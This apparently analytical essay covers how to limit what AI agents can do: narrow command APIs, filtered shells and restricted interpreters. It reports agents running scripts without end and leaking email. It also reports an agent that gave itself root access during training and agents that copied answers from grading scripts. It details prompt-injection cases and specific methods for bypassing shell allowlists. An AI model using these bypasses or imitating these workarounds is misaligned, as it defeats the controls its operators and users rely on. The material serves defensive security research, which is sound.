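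Agents also left programs running after a task should have ended. A researcher asked Ash to watch a file for changes, having set it up so that each check would change the file. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and announced that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what ten such requests would do, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources but left both scripts running. Ash and Flux were also told to answer each other's messages. According to a correction by Shapira and colleagues in a later web version of the paper, this exchange lasted about an hour before the agents stopped their own scheduled jobs. The original paper gives the duration as at least nine days.

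In the fifth case, a researcher asked Doug and Mira to remember all their conversations with her, and each began a file that grew with every exchange. She then sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 MB each, and the mail server stopped working. Ten such attachments total only about 100 MB, a small fraction of a 20 GB disk, so the emails probably hit a limit in the mail service. Neither agent warned its owner about the growing burden.

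The other six cases depended mainly on conversation. Jarvis refused to give a researcher a social security number but revealed it when asked for the whole email. The company behind Kimi cut off Quinn's answers on politically sensitive subjects. A researcher who was upset about a real privacy lapse pressured Ash into a series of concessions. Doug taught Mira how to download research papers. Ash obeyed rules that a researcher had slipped into an outside document linked from its memory, and it sent a false alarm about a named person to its entire contact list.

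A fixed set of commands would have prevented some of these failures. An agent can't start an endless background script or overwrite its own instructions if no command lets it. The email leaks would have been harder to prevent, because an assistant that manages a mailbox has to read and send mail whatever interface it uses. The software would have needed to check who was asking and what each person was allowed to see. Preventing the storage problem requires a quota, whether or not the agent has a shell.

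### Agents that had the means and declined

Shapira and colleagues also describe five attacks that failed, one of which resembles the coin ledger example. After Jarvis had handed over private emails, the same researcher claimed that a bank account number in one of them was wrong and asked Jarvis to correct it. Jarvis also had access to the storage where the mail software kept its data, so it could have tried to edit the records directly. The researcher argued that the shared storage must exist for this purpose. Jarvis refused each time and insisted on handling emails only through the mail software's interface.

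Ash refused to publish a fake system update designed to spread from agent to agent. The update contained encoded instructions telling other agents to send their identifiers to an outside address and post false warnings of a data wipe. Ash decoded the instructions and identified them as an attempt to steal data. It also refused when the researcher put the instructions in an image, and it rejected more than a dozen variations that used fake administrator tags.

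In another case Doug warned Mira that a researcher was making the same suspicious file requests to both of them. Mira, which had already complied, agreed to stop.

On the project's home page, Shapira and colleagues present these as cases in which the agents "got it right". They show that a model's judgement can hold where no software enforces a limit, but the agents' judgement was uneven. Jarvis protected emails from tampering just after disclosing them. Ash, which had refused the fake update, later sent out the false alarm when a researcher posed as its owner. Doug and Mira correctly rejected an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's Discord account, but for a poor reason, since they had relied on confirmation from that same account.

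### How far the study's findings reach

The exploratory study aimed to find out which failures can happen. A single example can show that a failure is possible, but the study's eleven examples can't be used to calculate a failure rate. The researchers didn't record every unsuccessful attempt, and several of them had tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. Humans also prompted most of the agents' actions, partly because scheduled tasks often failed to run in the early days. The results are therefore weak evidence of what such agents would do if left alone for two weeks.

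The setup was also more permissive than OpenClaw's makers recommend. OpenClaw doesn't give agents such free use of the shell by default, and its makers warn in their security guidance that the agents are not meant for several users and that untrusted people should not have direct access to the agents' chat channels. The study is therefore a poor test of OpenClaw as intended, though a fairly good test of a shared environment, where strangers' messages are hard to avoid. However, each agent had its own machine, so the study didn't test what happens when several agents have shells on one computer with shared records. It also had no comparison group with a narrower interface. Both underlying models have since had successors, which may be less vulnerable to some of the same tricks.

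Some details may still change, because Agents of Chaos' *Suggestions* page lists proposed corrections to claims in the paper that conflict with the session logs. The change from nine days to one hour is large enough to affect how one reads the case on loops, but it does not change the account of the two endless scripts.

### When the command an agent needs is missing

Ash's email setup was lost because the mail program had a drastic command but no precise one for handling an ordinary request. The program could send and display messages but could not delete, move or archive them. Ash knew that the program's `reset` command would affect every email. An agent with only these commands and no shell could have done the same damage.

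OpenAI describes a case from the training of an internal research model. The agent had to publish a post on a locally run social media site with an "updated" time of noon on 22 April 2025, but the interface offered no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment widely and found that its browser had root privileges. It used them to overwrite the system's settings for who may act as root, gave itself root access, and then got into a running process to change the time. The training system rewarded it for completing the task.

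A site normally sets such times itself, so that readers can trust them. The agent broke this invariant, which is like the ones in the coin ledger, for one post. Its instructions required a particular time, though, which implied that it was allowed to set one. An operator may leave out a command by mistake, as seems to have happened with deleting emails, or on purpose, because the command would let agents get around a rule. An agent that finds a command missing often can't tell why.

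OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning of the models involved and found that they had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment during training. This was particularly common when expected tools or internet access were missing or broken. In one training run, the rate of such probing rose over the period OpenAI examined. Each rewarded workaround can make the next one more likely, so a missing command in training may affect how a model behaves later, even when nothing is missing.

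Training all of this persistence away would be a mistake. When a website blocked Mira's attempt to download a paper, Doug suggested another of the site's addresses, which worked. Most owners would be pleased with an agent that did this. OpenAI concedes that people often want a capable agent to take shortcuts, which makes the boundary hard to draw in training.

Whether a narrow API prevents workarounds or encourages them depends mostly on what else the agent can access. If the API is the only way to act and its code has no vulnerabilities, a missing command usually means that the task fails. The agent may misuse the commands it has, as Ash did with `reset`, but it can't create new ones. If the agent also has a shell, the API no longer limits what it can do. The API is then just the most convenient option, and every gap in it gives the agent a reason to use the shell instead. The browser in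 the timestamp case had a similar effect because it let the agent do far more than the site's interface did.

The Jarvis case is some evidence that agents with shell access don't always work around a gap. Jarvis had a plausible route to the mail records and a person urging it to use it, but it declined. However, the person was a stranger, and Jarvis had no unfinished task of its own that depended on the edit. The agent in the timestamp case had such a task, and it was also in training, where success was rewarded. The two cases also involved different models, so we can't tell from them which of these differences mattered.

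To test this properly, researchers would give the same model the same tasks in four versions, with and without the necessary command and with and without a shell, and count how often it used a method that wasn't permitted. Neither Shapira's team nor OpenAI ran this comparison. If the argument above is right, most workarounds should appear in the version that has a shell but lacks the command. If workarounds were nearly as common when the model had both, the shell itself would be the main problem, and filling gaps in the API would do little to prevent them.

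A missing command can also take away an agent's safest option. During the dispute over privacy, Ash said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it answered whenever someone new addressed it. It had no way to mute a conversation. Shapira and colleagues point out that even an agent with perfect judgement would have failed here.

None of the example town's four commands takes down a notice, so if the baker wants to withdraw an offer of yesterday's bread, it can only post a correction. With a shell and write access to the board's file, it could delete the notice, but a mistake in the script might delete the carpenter's notices too. A `remove` command that accepts only the caller's own posts would fill this gap without that risk. The operator could find other gaps by reading the log of refused requests and by giving agents a command for reporting that a task can't be done. Some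 refused requests will be for things the rules forbid, though. An operator who keeps a shell for unforeseen tasks has to make sure it can't reach the ledger or the clerk's key.

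## Why filtering shell commands is weaker than it looks

Many coding agents use a filtered shell as a compromise between a command API and an open shell. Commands on the filter's list run immediately, and any others need a person's approval. The user doesn't have to approve every harmless search, and agents can use standard programs such as `grep` and `git`. The security firm Trail of Bits points out in *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* that these programs are faster and better tested than replacements an agent's developer would write.

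These filters have a poor record. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) counted 171 security advisories published between July 2025 and October 2026 about ways to bypass them. Of these, 113 concerned OpenClaw, the framework behind Ash and the other agents that Shapira and colleagues studied, and 58 concerned ten mainstream coding agents.

### Two readings of the same text

The filter parses the agent's text and decides whether to allow it, and then the shell parses the same text again. Before running the command, the shell removes quotation marks, replaces variables with their values, runs any nested commands and splits the result into words. For example, `cat $REPORT` displays whichever file the variable `REPORT` names. The filter receives the same eleven characters whether that file is a weather report or the clerk's private memory. To tell the difference, it would have to repeat the shell's work with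 the same variables at the same moment.

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) examines three bypasses that OpenClaw's developers patched as separate bugs between 22 and 24 February 2026. It traces all three to the premise that parsing a command's text is enough to identify the command. In one, the filter misread a backslash followed by a line break. The shell removes both characters and joins the text on either side, and the joined text contained a nested command that the filter had missed.

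The published flaws fall into four classes: parsing differences, permitted programs that can start other programs, commands that change the environment for later ones, and rules that one part of the software checks but another doesn't enforce. Vendors have patched a well-known example of each, and each example has a CVE number.

### Parsing differences

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had two flaws of this kind. Until version 1.3 fixed the first, an agent could get an unlisted command past the filter by nesting it inside a permitted one, according to *CVE-2025-54131* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. But from version 1.3.4, the filter missed nested commands written in a shorthand that the shell expands into separate words. HiddenLayer's *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025) describes this second flaw, CVE-2025-62354.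 HiddenLayer, a security company, reported it in July 2025, and Cursor fixed it in version 2.0 that autumn. In its reply, Cursor called the allowlist "best-effort, not a security boundary".

Using an established parser doesn't rule out such errors. Li found a defect in tree-sitter-bash, an open-source parser that several agents rely on. With certain two-line inputs, the parser treated the second command as part of the first command's arguments. Mistral Vibe and Google's Gemini CLI had rules against particular commands, but the rules had no effect on the second command because the parser hadn't identified it as a command.

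On Windows, Gemini CLI used the parser from PowerShell, the Windows shell, but its command filter still failed. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman explain why in *Bad Vibes*, a talk at the Black Hat Asia 2026 security conference. Gemini CLI compared everything the parser classified as a command with the allowlist, but PowerShell is also a full programming language, and some of its other expressions can start programs too.

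### Permitted programs that can start other programs

A command can be harmful even when the filter parses it exactly as the shell does. Many programs that seem only to read or display files, such as `find`, have options for writing files or running other programs.

Claude Code used to approve several such programs by default, including `man`, `sort` and `sed`, after checking their arguments for dangerous patterns. *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways* (RyotaK, 2026) describes eight ways around those checks, all recorded as CVE-2025-66032. Some used dangerous options that the patterns had left out. One abbreviated a `git` option that the patterns blocked only by its full name. Another used `sed`'s own editing language, which has an instruction for running shell commands. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), attributes the flaw to parsing errors, which fits some of the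 eight better than others. Anthropic fixed the eight bypasses in version 1.0.93 by listing what was permitted instead of what was forbidden.

Li tested how common this weakness is. The test used 55 commands that were built only from permitted inspection programs but wrote a file or started a program against the rules. Li ran each command through the filters of eight coding agents, and separately ran it in the Bash shell in an isolated container to record what it did. Six filters approved between 39 and 47 of the 55 commands. Mistral Vibe, which has hand-written checks for 15 programs, approved 20, and the open-source agent Continue approved nine.

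One of the cases used `uniq`, a program for removing repeated lines. Given two file names, it reads the first file and writes to the second. Six of the eight filters approved a command that used this feature to write outside the project folder.

### Commands that change the setting for later ones

Some commands, called built-ins, are part of the shell itself. Several change environment variables, which can determine, for instance, which program displays the output of later commands.

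Cursor ran some shell built-ins without approval even when the user's allowlist was empty. *The Agent Security Paradox* (Lisichkin, 2026) shows how an attacker could exploit this. Instructions planted in a web page lead the agent to change a variable and then run an ordinary `git` command. The user approves the `git` command or has already allowlisted it, and `git` then starts the attacker's program. Some variants ran the attacker's code immediately, without any approval.

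Cursor fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-22708, in version 2.3, about five months after learning of it. The editor now requires approval for any command its checker can't classify. Later, in September 2026, HiddenLayer published the same kind of flaw in Mistral Vibe, whose filter ignored variable settings written in front of a permitted command.

A filter that judges each command separately can easily miss these attacks, because the final command is harmless under normal settings. Lisichkin showed that an agent could write the changed settings into a file that the shell reads whenever it starts. In a long-running environment, a routine command in another session could then trigger the attack weeks later.

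### Rules checked in one place but not enforced in another

A correct filter can also fail because another part of the software ignores its decision or its list. Google's advisory for Gemini CLI, republished as OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), describes two such faults. The program asked users whether to trust a project folder before loading the folder's settings, but when it ran unattended it trusted the folder automatically, so a stranger could submit code with settings that ran commands on the machine. Separately, an auto-approval mode ignored the user's detailed allowlist, so a rule meant to permit only `echo` permitted every command.

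Google fixed both faults in version 0.39.1. The advisory's number is CVE-2026-12537, but the catalogue's description, reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), mentions only the malicious settings file, which could run code on the host machine before the sandbox started.

Li found a similar fault in OpenAI's Codex CLI. A user could put the agent in a read-only sandbox and also list inspection programs that it could run without asking. When a command matched the list, Codex ran it outside the sandbox, although the user had meant only to skip some prompts. The sandbox alone prevented lasting file changes in all 55 of Li's test cases, but with the list added, 39 of the commands ran outside it. Li reported the study's new faults to the vendors on 22 November 2026.

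### How widespread the failures are

Ashkenazi and Tsukerman, who work at Palo Alto Networks, sent vendors more than 80 reports before they stopped counting. They list 26 reports of command injection across 16 products, which had led to seven CVE numbers, 43 of faults in file access, which had led to nine, and 13 of sandbox escapes, which had led to one. A product with few CVE numbers may therefore have many known flaws. Readers can't use the report totals to rank products either, because the researchers may not have spent equal effort on each.

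In *GuardFall*, a survey published by the security vendor Adversa AI on 30 June 2026, Ben Simon (2026) reports that ten of eleven popular open-source agents were exploitable. He called each agent's command-checking code directly and fed it commands disguised in five ways, including extra quotation marks, nested commands and encoded text. He ran 13 to 23 cases per agent, depending on which disguises applied to its filter. Where a disguise worked, he also ran the full agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave it hostile material such as a poisoned README file, and checked whether a marker file had changed.

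"Ten of eleven" is a poor measure of how often filters fail, because only five of those ten agents relied on one. Hermes, opencode and Goose matched patterns against the raw text and missed almost everything. Opencode let through all 16 cases and Goose let through 22 of 23. Roo Code's filter and Cline's optional one split the text into words first. Cline's let through 2 of 13 cases and Roo Code's 4 of 18. Three other agents had no filter and depended on human approval, which users can switch off. The remaining two ran commands in a container, which worked until Ben Simon switched to the documented mode that runs commands directly on the host.

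The attacks also worked only if the agent ran commands without human approval and the model did not refuse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reliably refused a direct request to run a destructive command, but it issued the same command when the request looked like a routine part of building a project. Newer models may refuse more often, but that would not fix the filters. Ben Simon didn't test closed-source agents.

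Li's later university study supports the main finding with different tests, which is useful because the finding came from a company that sells security and has a commercial reason to publish alarming results. Li ran eight complete agents with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. With restrictions configured, the forbidden effect occurred in 32 of 33 trials with the first model and 24 of 33 with the second. In most of the trials where it didn't occur, the DeepSeek model had declined to run anything. Li chose the commands because they exposed known gaps, so the figures don't show how often a filter would fail in ordinary use.

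### The design that passed GuardFall

Continue was the only agent that passed. Its filter splits the line into words as the shell would, which removes misleading quotation marks. It prompts the user if the line contains a variable, or if a command sends its output to a shell or another program that runs code. It extracts nested commands and checks them by the same rules, and the outer command can't get a more permissive verdict than the inner one. It also blocks a fixed list of destructive commands, regardless of the user's settings.

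This filter either blocked each of Ben Simon's 21 disguised commands or prompted the user about it. But it does not work out what a variable will contain, and it passes the hard cases to a person, so the result depends on somebody being there to answer. When Ben Simon ran Continue's command-line version in automatic mode, which drops these prompts, 18 of 24 attacks ran or would have run, and the fixed list blocked the other six.

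The prompts are also a burden in normal use. Continue prompts the user about harmless commands, such as one that creates a folder named after the current month. Li measured this burden for seven of the agents, using 161 harmless read-only commands. For each filter, the table shows the share of these commands it referred to the user and the share of the 55 harmful commands it approved.

| Agent | Harmful commands approved | Harmless commands referred to the user |
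|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen Code | 85.5% | 1.9% |
| Roo Code | 74.5% | 2.5% |
| OpenCode | 74.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 74.5% | 3.7% |
| Codex CLI | 70.9% | 23.0% |
| Mistral Vibe | 36.4% | 17.4% |
| Continue | 16.4% | 11.2% |

The four filters that prompted users least often approved most of the harmful commands, but Codex shows that frequent prompts don't guarantee safety. Its filter is strict about shell syntax and approved only 2.1% of a separate set of 968 attacks. The 55 commands in the table, however, use simple syntax and do their damage through a program's arguments, which Codex's rules largely ignored.

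### Running programs without a shell

A more thorough remedy is to bypass the shell and have the agent's software start a named program through the operating system, with a list of arguments. No shell then expands variables or runs nested commands, so the two readings can't differ in that way.

The program still interprets its arguments, though. Trail of Bits attacked agents that already ran commands this way and made them execute arbitrary code through the options of permitted programs. One agent had a separate handler for each tool, which is close to a command API. Its file-search handler inserted the agent's search term into a list of arguments, and when the term looked like an option, the search program treated it as one. Developers can often prevent this by putting a separator, usually two hyphens, before the agent's text so that the program treats the text as data.

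Li's own system, ShellPlan, combines both precautions. It accepts a limited part of the Bash language, translates each line once into a structured plan, checks that plan, and then runs the same plan without a shell. For 20 common programs, including `git` with six of its subcommands, it also has a list of permitted arguments and refers anything else to the user. An early version without these lists still approved 32 of the 55 harmful commands in the table, so removing the second reading was not enough.

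The finished version of ShellPlan approved none of 4,174 attack cases and referred 7.5% of the 161 harmless commands to the user. In a test with ten models, 62 of 90 attacks succeeded without a filter and none succeeded with ShellPlan. The agents completed 74 of 100 harmless tasks with ShellPlan, down from 93 without a filter, and most of the drop was among smaller models. The six strongest models completed all 36 of their standard development tasks.

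ShellPlan's proof of safety covers only programs with known behaviour. It excludes programs such as `make` and `pytest`, which run whatever code a project contains. In Ben Simon's attack on an agent called Plandex, the agent ran a project's tests with an ordinary command, and the project's build file deleted the user's cloud credentials. A filter would have found nothing suspicious in the command text. Coding agents have to run project code constantly, so this limit affects their main work.

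### Cleaning up the text before judging it

Another approach keeps the shell but removes disguises before deciding. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, published such a checker in July 2026. It rewrites the command in a standard form by normalising quotation marks, unwrapping nested shells and decoding some encoded text. It then gives the command four scores between 0 and 1, for the type of operation ($s_{\text{sem}}$), the files involved ($s_{\text{path}}$), matches with known attacks ($s_{\text{pat}}$) and suspicious structure ($\delta$), and combines them:

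$$\text{score} = 0.3\,s_{\text{sem}} + 0.3\,s_{\text{path}} + 0.3\,s_{\text{pat}} + 0.1\,\delta$$

CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15 and blocks one that scores 0.35 or more. In between, it blocks the command if one piece of evidence is strong enough and otherwise passes it to a language model to decide. One test command would have started a hidden program whenever the shell closed. It scored 0.6 for its type of operation and zero on everything else, which gave it an overall score of 0.18, so it went to the language model, which blocked it.

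On 549 test commands, CARE caught 167 of the 220 dangerous ones (75.9%) and wrongly blocked 3 of the 329 safe ones (0.9%), taking 2.3 milliseconds on average. If 1% of an agent's commands were dangerous, then out of 10,000 commands CARE would catch about 76 dangerous ones, miss 24 and block 90 safe ones. A lower threshold raised detection to 96.8% and false alarms to 23%. On sets of less familiar commands, false alarms reached 8 to 13%.

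CARE did worse on 600 attack commands written by a language model. In a test container, 74.8% of them succeeded without a filter and 52.5% succeeded with CARE. The share fell to 37.3% when CARE blocked doubtful cases instead of sending them to its language model, which had approved some real attacks. The same model had written the attacks, which may have made it poor at recognizing them.

A detection rate of 76% also offers little protection against repeated attempts. If CARE had an independent 76% chance of catching each of five dangerous commands, at least one would get through about 75% of the time. An attacker could do better by learning from each refusal. CARE checks one command at a time, so it can miss an attack spread over several harmless-looking steps. Liu and colleagues describe it as an addition to a sandbox, not a replacement.

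### What filters are still good for

Filters work best when nobody is trying to get past them. An agent about to delete the wrong folder by mistake will usually write the command in its plain form, which even a simple pattern can catch. SWE-agent, one of the two agents in GuardFall that use a container, has a filter that blocks interactive programs such as text editors because they would leave the agent stuck. Its developers don't present the filter as a security measure.

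Filters can also reduce approval prompts. People who have to approve every `ls` soon stop reading the prompts or switch them off, so approving routine commands automatically can leave them more attention for the unusual ones. But a filter's approval becomes a risk when it also removes another protection, as it did in Codex, or leads a user to think human checks are no longer needed.

Security researchers disagree about how much more to expect from filters. Lisichkin would drop allowlists and let agents run any command in isolation, and Trail of Bits also recommends a sandbox as the main defence. Ben Simon objects that a container can't protect a programmer's real files and passwords if the agent needs them inside it, and he wants a strong filter that users can't switch off. He is right about the container, but the attack on Plandex would have got past such a filter too. Keeping passwords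 out of the agent's reach would protect them better than a container or a filter.

In the example town, the operator could give every agent a shell with a filter that rejects any line containing `ledger.txt`. The filter would probably stop the carpenter from restoring Tuesday's ledger in good faith, because the carpenter has no reason to hide the file's name, but it would not stop a script that assembles the name from two pieces while it runs. If the agents' accounts have no permission to write to the ledger, the operating system blocks both attempts, even if they pass the filter.

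## Letting agents write programs that can only call approved commands

A fixed set of commands makes repetitive work slow. Suppose the baker in the example town overcharged four customers and wants to refund each of them two coins, as long as it has enough coins. For each customer, it has to check its purse, make the payment and send an explanation. This can take twelve commands, and the model has to read results along the way, whereas a programmer would write a short loop to do the same job.

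Agents that can't write code also can't filter large results before reading them. To find the cheapest flour among 500 notices, the baker's model has to read all 500, while a program could find it almost instantly. The operator could add a command for group refunds or finding the lowest price, but only for combinations that someone foresaw.

### What agents gain from writing code

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) made an early comparison of three ways for models to act: writing Python, filling in structured records in JSON, and writing commands as text. It tested 17 models in each format on 82 tasks that usually required several tools, such as planning a trip. Code did best, or tied for best, with 12 of the models. The strongest model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code and 53.7% with text, its next best format. It also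 needed about two fewer turns per task with code than with text.

In late 2025 two companies promoted having agents write code as a way to save tokens. Both used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes two ways ordinary tool calls use up tokens. An agent connected to thousands of tools may have to read hundreds of thousands of tokens of tool descriptions before it reaches the user's request. The results of each call also pass through the model. If a user asks an agent to copy the transcript of a two-hour meeting into a sales record, the model reads the whole transcript and then writes it out again, which can add 50,000 tokens. A program can copy the transcript without the model reading it. In Anthropic's example, an agent that wrote code and loaded only the tool descriptions it needed used 2,000 tokens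 instead of 150,000.

In *Code Mode*, a post for the internet company Cloudflare, Varda and Pai suggest that models might also be better at writing code than at calling tools because their training data includes code from millions of real projects but only a small, artificial set of tool calls. In a follow-up, also called *Code Mode*, Carey presents Cloudflare's entire API to agents in about 1,000 tokens. Both companies had a commercial interest, since Anthropic created MCP and sells models that write the code, while Cloudflare sells a service that runs it. The 98.7% saving also comes from one constructed example, so typical savings could be much smaller.

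Later tests still found large token savings. In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) fixed the main hypotheses and analysis before running three open-weight models on 119 tasks in a simulated company with 42 tools. Having the models write code cut token use by 70 to 90%. The success rate rose from 85.7% to 99.2% with Qwen3.8-27B and from 36.1% to 55.5% with Nemotron-3-Nano. With Gemma-4 it rose by only 2.5 points, which could be due to chance.

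These gains depended on good documentation. A model that makes one call at a time receives each result before using it, but a model that writes a program needs to be told in advance what form the results will take. When Rai removed the notes on what each tool returns, Nemotron's success rate with code fell to 16.0%, less than half its rate with ordinary calls. Gemma's fell from 89.1% to 66.4%, while Qwen's barely changed.

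Whether code works better than ordinary calls also depends on the model. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) found that code matched or beat ordinary calls with 11 of 14 models. Code lowered accuracy by about 20 to 27 points with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini because these models wrote line breaks in a form that Python couldn't run. The newer GPT-5.6 models did better with code than without it.

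*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) found that code saved tokens, turns and time at similar quality on most tasks, and worked especially well when one result led to many independent calls. Ordinary calls had an advantage in open-ended research, where the right next step depends on the previous result. A program has to include every branch before it starts, and on some of the largest tasks the agent's program left out a necessary one. An agent can reduce this problem by writing several short programs and reading the results in between, but it gives up some of the savings.

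### A program whose only effects are commands

A restricted interpreter provides many of these benefits without a shell. The agent's program can use variables, loops and conditions freely, but the only functions that reach anything outside the program are the environment's commands. With such an interpreter, the baker can send all its refunds in five lines:

```
refund = 2
for name in ["carpenter", "clerk", "miller", "smith"]:
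    if look("purse") >= refund:
        give(name, refund)
        say(name, "A refund for yesterday's bread")
```

When the interpreter reaches `give`, it sends the town's server the same request the baker could have sent by hand and waits for the reply. The server checks and records the payment as before, so the interpreter never changes the ledger itself.

The server therefore receives an ordinary series of commands from the baker, whatever the program looks like. The earlier proof covers every such series, so the town still has 1,000 coins after each command. Nobody has to inspect the program or predict what it will do, so Rice's theorem is no obstacle. If a faulty program pays the carpenter in an endless loop, the baker will run out of coins and the server will refuse further payments, but the program can't create any coins.

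However, the program is not a transaction. If it crashes after two of the four refunds, only the first two customers have their coins, and running it again would pay them twice. The operator could let agents group commands so that they all take effect or none do, but the server would then have to hold back messages until the end, because it can't undo a message that someone has read.

### What the language must leave out

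Ordinary programming languages let programs do many things besides call approved commands. In Python, an `import` line can load a library that starts other programs or opens network connections, and the built-in `open` function reads and writes files. The operator has to remove or restrict both, because a program that can write to the ledger file can change it without calling `give`.

Reflection is harder to remove. This set of features lets a running program examine and change its own parts, for example by looking up a function by name or finding a value's class. Programmers use it for debugging and testing. In a restricted interpreter, an agent might start from a harmless value, such as a number, and follow its links to other parts of the language until it reaches a function the operator meant to hide.

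*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system built around the programming language Scala. A program can use a file or a network connection only if it holds an object, called a capability, that grants this access. Before the agent's code runs, the compiler checks it and rejects reflection, library functions that could have hidden effects, and unchecked type conversions, which let a program treat one kind of value as another. Agents performed about as well under these rules as without them.

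TACIT can also let a program work with a secret without revealing it. It puts the secret in a wrapper, and the program may apply a function to the contents only if that function holds no capabilities, so it can't write a file or send a message. The result stays wrapped too. In an example by Odersky and colleagues, an agent writes a program that compares confidential contracts and has a separate model without tools summarise the changes. The agent's own model never sees the text. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) uses types for a related purpose. In one of its case studies, the only data an agent's program can write to disk is data from DBLP, a database of computer science publications.

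Varda and Pai describe a simpler arrangement for JavaScript. Each program runs in a small, separate runtime that starts in milliseconds and has no internet access. Approved tools appear there as objects whose functions the program can call. The software that supervises the agent holds the passwords for these tools and adds them to requests outside the runtime, so the agent's code can't leak the passwords. The town's operator could protect the clerk's key in the same way, by moving it from the clerk's memory file to the server and adding a `pay_bill` command, though the clerk could still pay a false bill.

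### Limits on time, memory and calls

A program that uses only approved commands can still run forever. Since no checker can identify every endless loop in advance, the interpreter has to count the steps the program takes and stop it at a limit.

Counting steps doesn't limit memory, though. A program that doubles a one-character text 40 times takes few steps but ends up with about a trillion characters. The operator therefore needs a separate memory limit, as well as a time limit for programs that spend most of their time waiting.

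The number of commands needs its own limit, because a loop could post 10,000 notices before anyone had read the first. This limit should apply to each agent over a period such as a day, because an agent could get around a per-program limit by sending more programs.

Rai's agents ran their programs in a process with limited resources, at most three times per task. Limits on repeated attempts matter because an agent that receives an error often rewrites its program and tries again. In an attack by Felendler and colleagues, a tool's description included an instruction to follow every connection with a step that invalidated it. The programs kept failing and the agent kept writing new ones, which a time limit on each program would not have stopped.

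### How much usefulness the restriction costs

*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary tool calls, programs that could call only the same tools, and a shell. It used two sets of office tasks. One simulates work at a software company, and the other consists of professional analysis in banking, consulting and law. The table shows the average score with each model, with the average number of tokens per task in brackets.

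| Interface | Software company, Opus 4.8 | Software company, GPT-5.5 | Professional analysis, Opus 4.8 | Professional analysis, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary calls | 44.9% (945,000) | 45.3% (465,000) | 41.1% (397,000) | 39.8% (328,000) |
| Restricted programs | 52.9% (406,000) | 45.1% (242,000) | 40.1% (337,000) | 37.8% (256,000) |
| Shell | 69.4% (264,000) | 67.1% (377,000) | 48.5% (215,000) | 44.6% (176,000) |

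Restricted programs saved tokens in every column but clearly raised the score in only one, and the shell did better in all of them. One likely reason is that a restricted interpreter lets agents combine commands in new ways but doesn't add any commands. Mak and colleagues wrote 60 tools for the software company, but these covered less than the shell did. In a version of the test that encouraged agents with shells to write reusable tools, some wrote programs for reading scanned PDFs, which had no equivalent among the 60. Agents also had trouble with the restricted programs. On the software company tasks, only 65.2% of calls that ran them succeeded, compared with 92.1% of shell calls.

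During development, agents also used the shell to cheat. They copied answers from grading scripts in a public repository, and read files about simulated coworkers instead of asking the coworkers. The researchers blocked both shortcuts before the runs in the table. They recommend a shell if an organisation can isolate the code, and restricted programs if its rules require a fixed list of tools. The town's ledger needs a fixed list, but an agent's private work on its own documents might not.

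### A world that its inhabitants programmed

People were writing programs inside a shared world long before language models could. LambdaMOO, a text-based world that Pavel Curtis founded at the research centre Xerox PARC in 1990, is still running. Around 1994 it had close to 10,000 members, with more than 300 connected at a time. They explored a copy of Curtis's house by typing commands and extended the world by writing programs in the server's own language.

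Every object had an owner, and other members could change it only as far as its permissions allowed. Administrators, known as wizards, could change anything. A program normally ran with its author's permissions rather than its user's, so using someone else's object did not give its code control over the user's own objects. The server also counted the steps each program ran, called ticks, and by default stopped a program started from a typed command after 30,000 ticks or five seconds. A separate quota limited how much each member could build.

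These protections did not prevent the virtual world's best-known crisis. In March 1993, a member called Mr. Bungle used a member-written program that printed text describing actions as if other people's characters had performed them. In a public room, he made two women's characters appear to perform sexual and degrading acts. The program only had to print text, so it did not need permission to change their characters.

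Three months earlier, Curtis had announced that the wizards would handle only technical matters and leave social ones to the members. The members had not set up a way to make decisions, and they couldn't agree on a response. One wizard then removed Mr. Bungle without waiting for a consensus. LambdaMOO introduced petitions and votes that summer, though the wizards later took back the power they had handed over.

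In the example town, the server would block the simplest version of this abuse by adding the author's name to every post. But the baker could still post a false account of something the clerk did, and a program could repeat it many times. Ownership rules and quotas can't determine whether such a post is acceptable, so the town would also need rules about conduct and someone with the authority to enforce them.

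### Tracking where each value came from

A restricted interpreter does not stop hostile text from influencing the program an agent writes. In another attack by Felendler and colleagues, a tool returned an error message containing an instruction to create an administrator account. The agent, running on GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, created the account in its next program. It did not need to escape the sandbox because it was allowed to use the tools involved.

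CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, addresses this problem by combining a restricted interpreter with the code-then-execute pattern. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works. A planning model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no outside data, and writes a program in Python. A second model, which has no tools, processes text from outside. Suppose the clerk's owner asks it to send the carpenter a summary of today's notices. The planning model might write:

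```
notices = look("board")
summary = ask_reader("Summarise these notices", notices)
say("carpenter", summary)
```

Here `ask_reader` sends the notices to the second model. As in the earlier calendar example, a hostile notice can distort the summary but can't add a step to the program. In a longer program, it could also affect which existing branch runs.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL limits what the data can do within the plan by labeling each value with its sources and permitted readers. The labels carry over to anything the program computes from the value, much as in the system by Jiang and colleagues that blocked the salary email. At each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments' labels against the operator's policies. It could let this summary go to the carpenter, because everyone may read the board, but block one that drew on the clerk's private memory file. *CaMeLoT*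 also checks the whole plan before it runs, which can enforce rules about order, such as requiring an approval before a payment.

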